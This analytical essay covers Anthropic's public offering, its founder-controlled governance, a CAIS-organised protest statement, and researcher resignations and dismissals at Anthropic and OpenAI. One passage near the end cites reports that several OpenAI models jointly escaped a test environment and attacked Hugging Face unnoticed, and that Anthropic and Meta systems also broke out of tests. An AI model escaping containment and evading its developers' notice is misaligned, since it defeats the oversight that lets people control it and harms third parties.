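Anthropic also cited safety to explain who runs the company, telling investors that its governance was consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A single special share gives its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, but no extra claim on the profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned shareholders they might find it hard to replace directors and managers.

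Technology founders often keep control of their companies without mentioning safety, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he held a majority of the votes at Facebook's public offering. This weakens the possible criticism that Anthropic's founders have used a public danger to justify keeping power over a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Compared with Zuckerberg, they gained little control by talking about safety, and they gave the trust a power over the board that Facebook's shareholders never had to accept.

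It is unclear how much the trust can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz thinks they can overrule it if Anthropic's employees support them, and that it seems to be a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The founders' votes would protect a decision to delay a dangerous model if shareholders wanted the revenue, but also a decision to release it if shareholders were frightened, so buyers of the shares have to trust the founders' judgement.

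### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the November protest, which it called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

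This is immanent critique, because the signers judge Anthropic by its own warnings and promises. They accept the company's account of the danger and ask why it behaves as it does, which makes them harder to dismiss than critics who think extinction is a fantasy. Anthropic's registration statement also provides a standard to judge it by, committing the company to the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

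The charge about AI self-improvement is the best supported, since Anthropic seems to have told investors that its business depends on it. This would not be hypocrisy if the argument that careful companies must build AI first is sound, because a company could then consistently fear a technology and race to build it.

The charge about pledges is partly right. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but not "quietly", since it announced the change on its own website. The charge about regulation is the hardest to assess, because "self-serving" can mean opposite things. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that CAIS accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. An opponent of AI regulation who signed the same sentence may have meant rules that were too strict and kept rivals out.

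The signers needed some vagueness because they agree on so little. They include Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned about extinction, and Émile Torres, who traced such warnings to eugenics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Holly Elmore, who runs a campaign to pause it. Other signers include three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Lawrence Lessig, who had called California's vetoed safety bill the bare minimum. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

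The signers are varied enough that a single shared interest is unlikely to explain the statement, but some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now runs another AI firm. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that strict rules might burden. Their signatures are weaker evidence than those of the mathematicians, who do not compete with Anthropic but have no special expertise on the company's conduct.

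Ten days later, in Nolan's article on the company's break with the safety movement, an Anthropic spokesperson said that it had sought "to create a race to the top on safety". The aim was to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Because this plan depends on safety attracting customers, the spokesperson's reply answers critics who think that safety's commercial appeal exposes a hidden motive. It is a weaker answer to people who want Anthropic to slow down, because competition can lead companies to sell safer products while still pushing them all to go faster.

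The statement also shows a drawback of immanent critique. Its introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build superintelligence too, but it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. If critics target only broken promises, the easiest way for a company to avoid criticism is to promise less, as Anthropic did in February. Critics who want safer AI also need a standard that applies to companies that never claimed to be careful.

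Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's promises are irrelevant to this comparison between companies. To support it, Adler would have to show that Anthropic is closer than its rivals to building something uncontrollable, or worse at controlling it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and had always paid too little attention to harm from existing AI. If she is right, Anthropic had little commitment to safety to abandon, whereas the signers who complain of weakened pledges imply that the pledges were once worth something.

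### Jacob Coxon and OpenAI's three researchers

Some of the dissent came from inside Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post in September 2026 after three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Fortune, 2026). He thought staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly.

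The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and that he told a newspaper the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. He had just left in protest and had little reason to flatter the company, so his statement is better evidence of its sincerity than the company's own claims. His case also confirms what critics say about recruitment, since the company's reputation attracted a researcher it might not otherwise have hired.

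The Associated Press reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

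In November OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its work from inside, which suggests it did not want to keep METR away altogether. The agreement fits both OpenAI's account, that the three had shared information improperly, and the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to decide what METR heard. Determining whether the three broke a rule would require their messages to METR and the policy in force at the time, and judging whether OpenAI applied the rule fairly would also require knowing how it had treated staff who broke it for reasons unrelated to safety.

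### What costly speech proves

People tend to believe someone who gives something up to speak out, reasoning that an insincere person would not think it worthwhile. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in pay and shares by resigning in protest, and expects to gain $500,000 from speaking fees and a new job. Resigning would cost the engineer $1.5 million overall, so only someone who valued speaking out at more than that would do it. If the expected gains were $3 million, even someone who did not care about safety might resign.

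Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Employees usually earn their shares gradually, so he may have given up a lot of money, but a critic would need the terms of his contract to know how much. It is also only partly clear what OpenAI's three researchers sacrificed. They lost their jobs, but unless they saw that danger beforehand, the loss doesn't show that they were willing to risk them.

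Making a sacrifice in protest can show that someone believes a warning, but not that the warning is true, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Nor does it show that those who stay are insincere, since someone who thinks a careful company must reach powerful AI first may regard staying as the harder duty. Nearly half of the more than 1,000 AI workers who had earlier called for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI worked at Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* notes that Amodei signed too. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, and he has not offered to slow Anthropic down unilaterally.

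### Allies who leave

Anthropic's relationship with safety researchers resembles the alliances Gramsci described, in which the leading group keeps its allies by making concessions. Nolan writes that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, which it long counted among its closest allies. The researchers gave Anthropic expertise and a good reputation in exchange for jobs, advanced models to study and a promise to pause if the danger became too great. That promise was a real concession, since keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic withdrew it in February, and by November some prominent allies were treating the company as a threat.

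By then Anthropic also had other supporters. It employed more than 5,000 people, and its corporate customers and investors had never asked for a pause. Gramsci's account suggests that a company in this position will concede less to its old allies because it needs them less.

But the researchers may have just become more frightened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a handful of OpenAI's models worked together to escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face without their developers noticing, and that systems at Anthropic and Meta also broke out of tests. Critics could separate the two explanations by asking former allies when they changed their minds. If most did so soon after February, rather than after the escapes, the broken promise probably mattered more than fear.

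The opponents share an adversary but have not agreed on what should replace its leadership, so they are not an alliance in Gramsci's sense. Elmore wants to halt the technology that Verdon wants to accelerate, and neither has conceded anything to the other. A bill to license advanced AI would probably split them at once. They are still contesting who may speak for safety, and Anthropic cannot stop them from using the word.

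### Sincere people and useful reputations

A defender of the field can argue that this dissent refutes the charge of ideology. If safety were just a story that benefits AI companies, people would not give up their jobs for it or turn it against the company that pays for much of the research. If the defender is right, dissenters will keep their beliefs after they leave and people who gain nothing from AI companies will share them, and both have happened. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

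This is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers are paid to pretend. But sincere people can spread an ideology too, and they may be more useful to a company because others trust them. A critic can therefore argue that safety staff lend their employer legitimacy whether or not they influence what it builds. If so, Anthropic's safety work would keep attracting customers and recruits even when the company overrules the people who do it. Resignations would change little, because the company could hire replacements drawn by the same reputation.

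As the critic would expect, Anthropic sold its shares on schedule after Coxon's resignation and still told investors that its future depended on self-improving AI. But it also turned down the Pentagon's terms and restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and both decisions cost it sales. Concern about misuse evidently affects which customers Anthropic accepts and which models it releases, but there is less sign so far that it affects how fast the company tries to build the next one.

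Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading towards $1 trillion by 28 November. Nobody has shown that the protest contributed to the fall, and investors were also selling other AI shares that month.

Records of disagreements inside the company would be more useful. If safety staff often asked for costly delays and often got them, they were restraining their employer as well as improving its image. If they got delays only when those cost little, the critic would have a strong case. METR's team inside Anthropic could count the requests and report how many the company granted.
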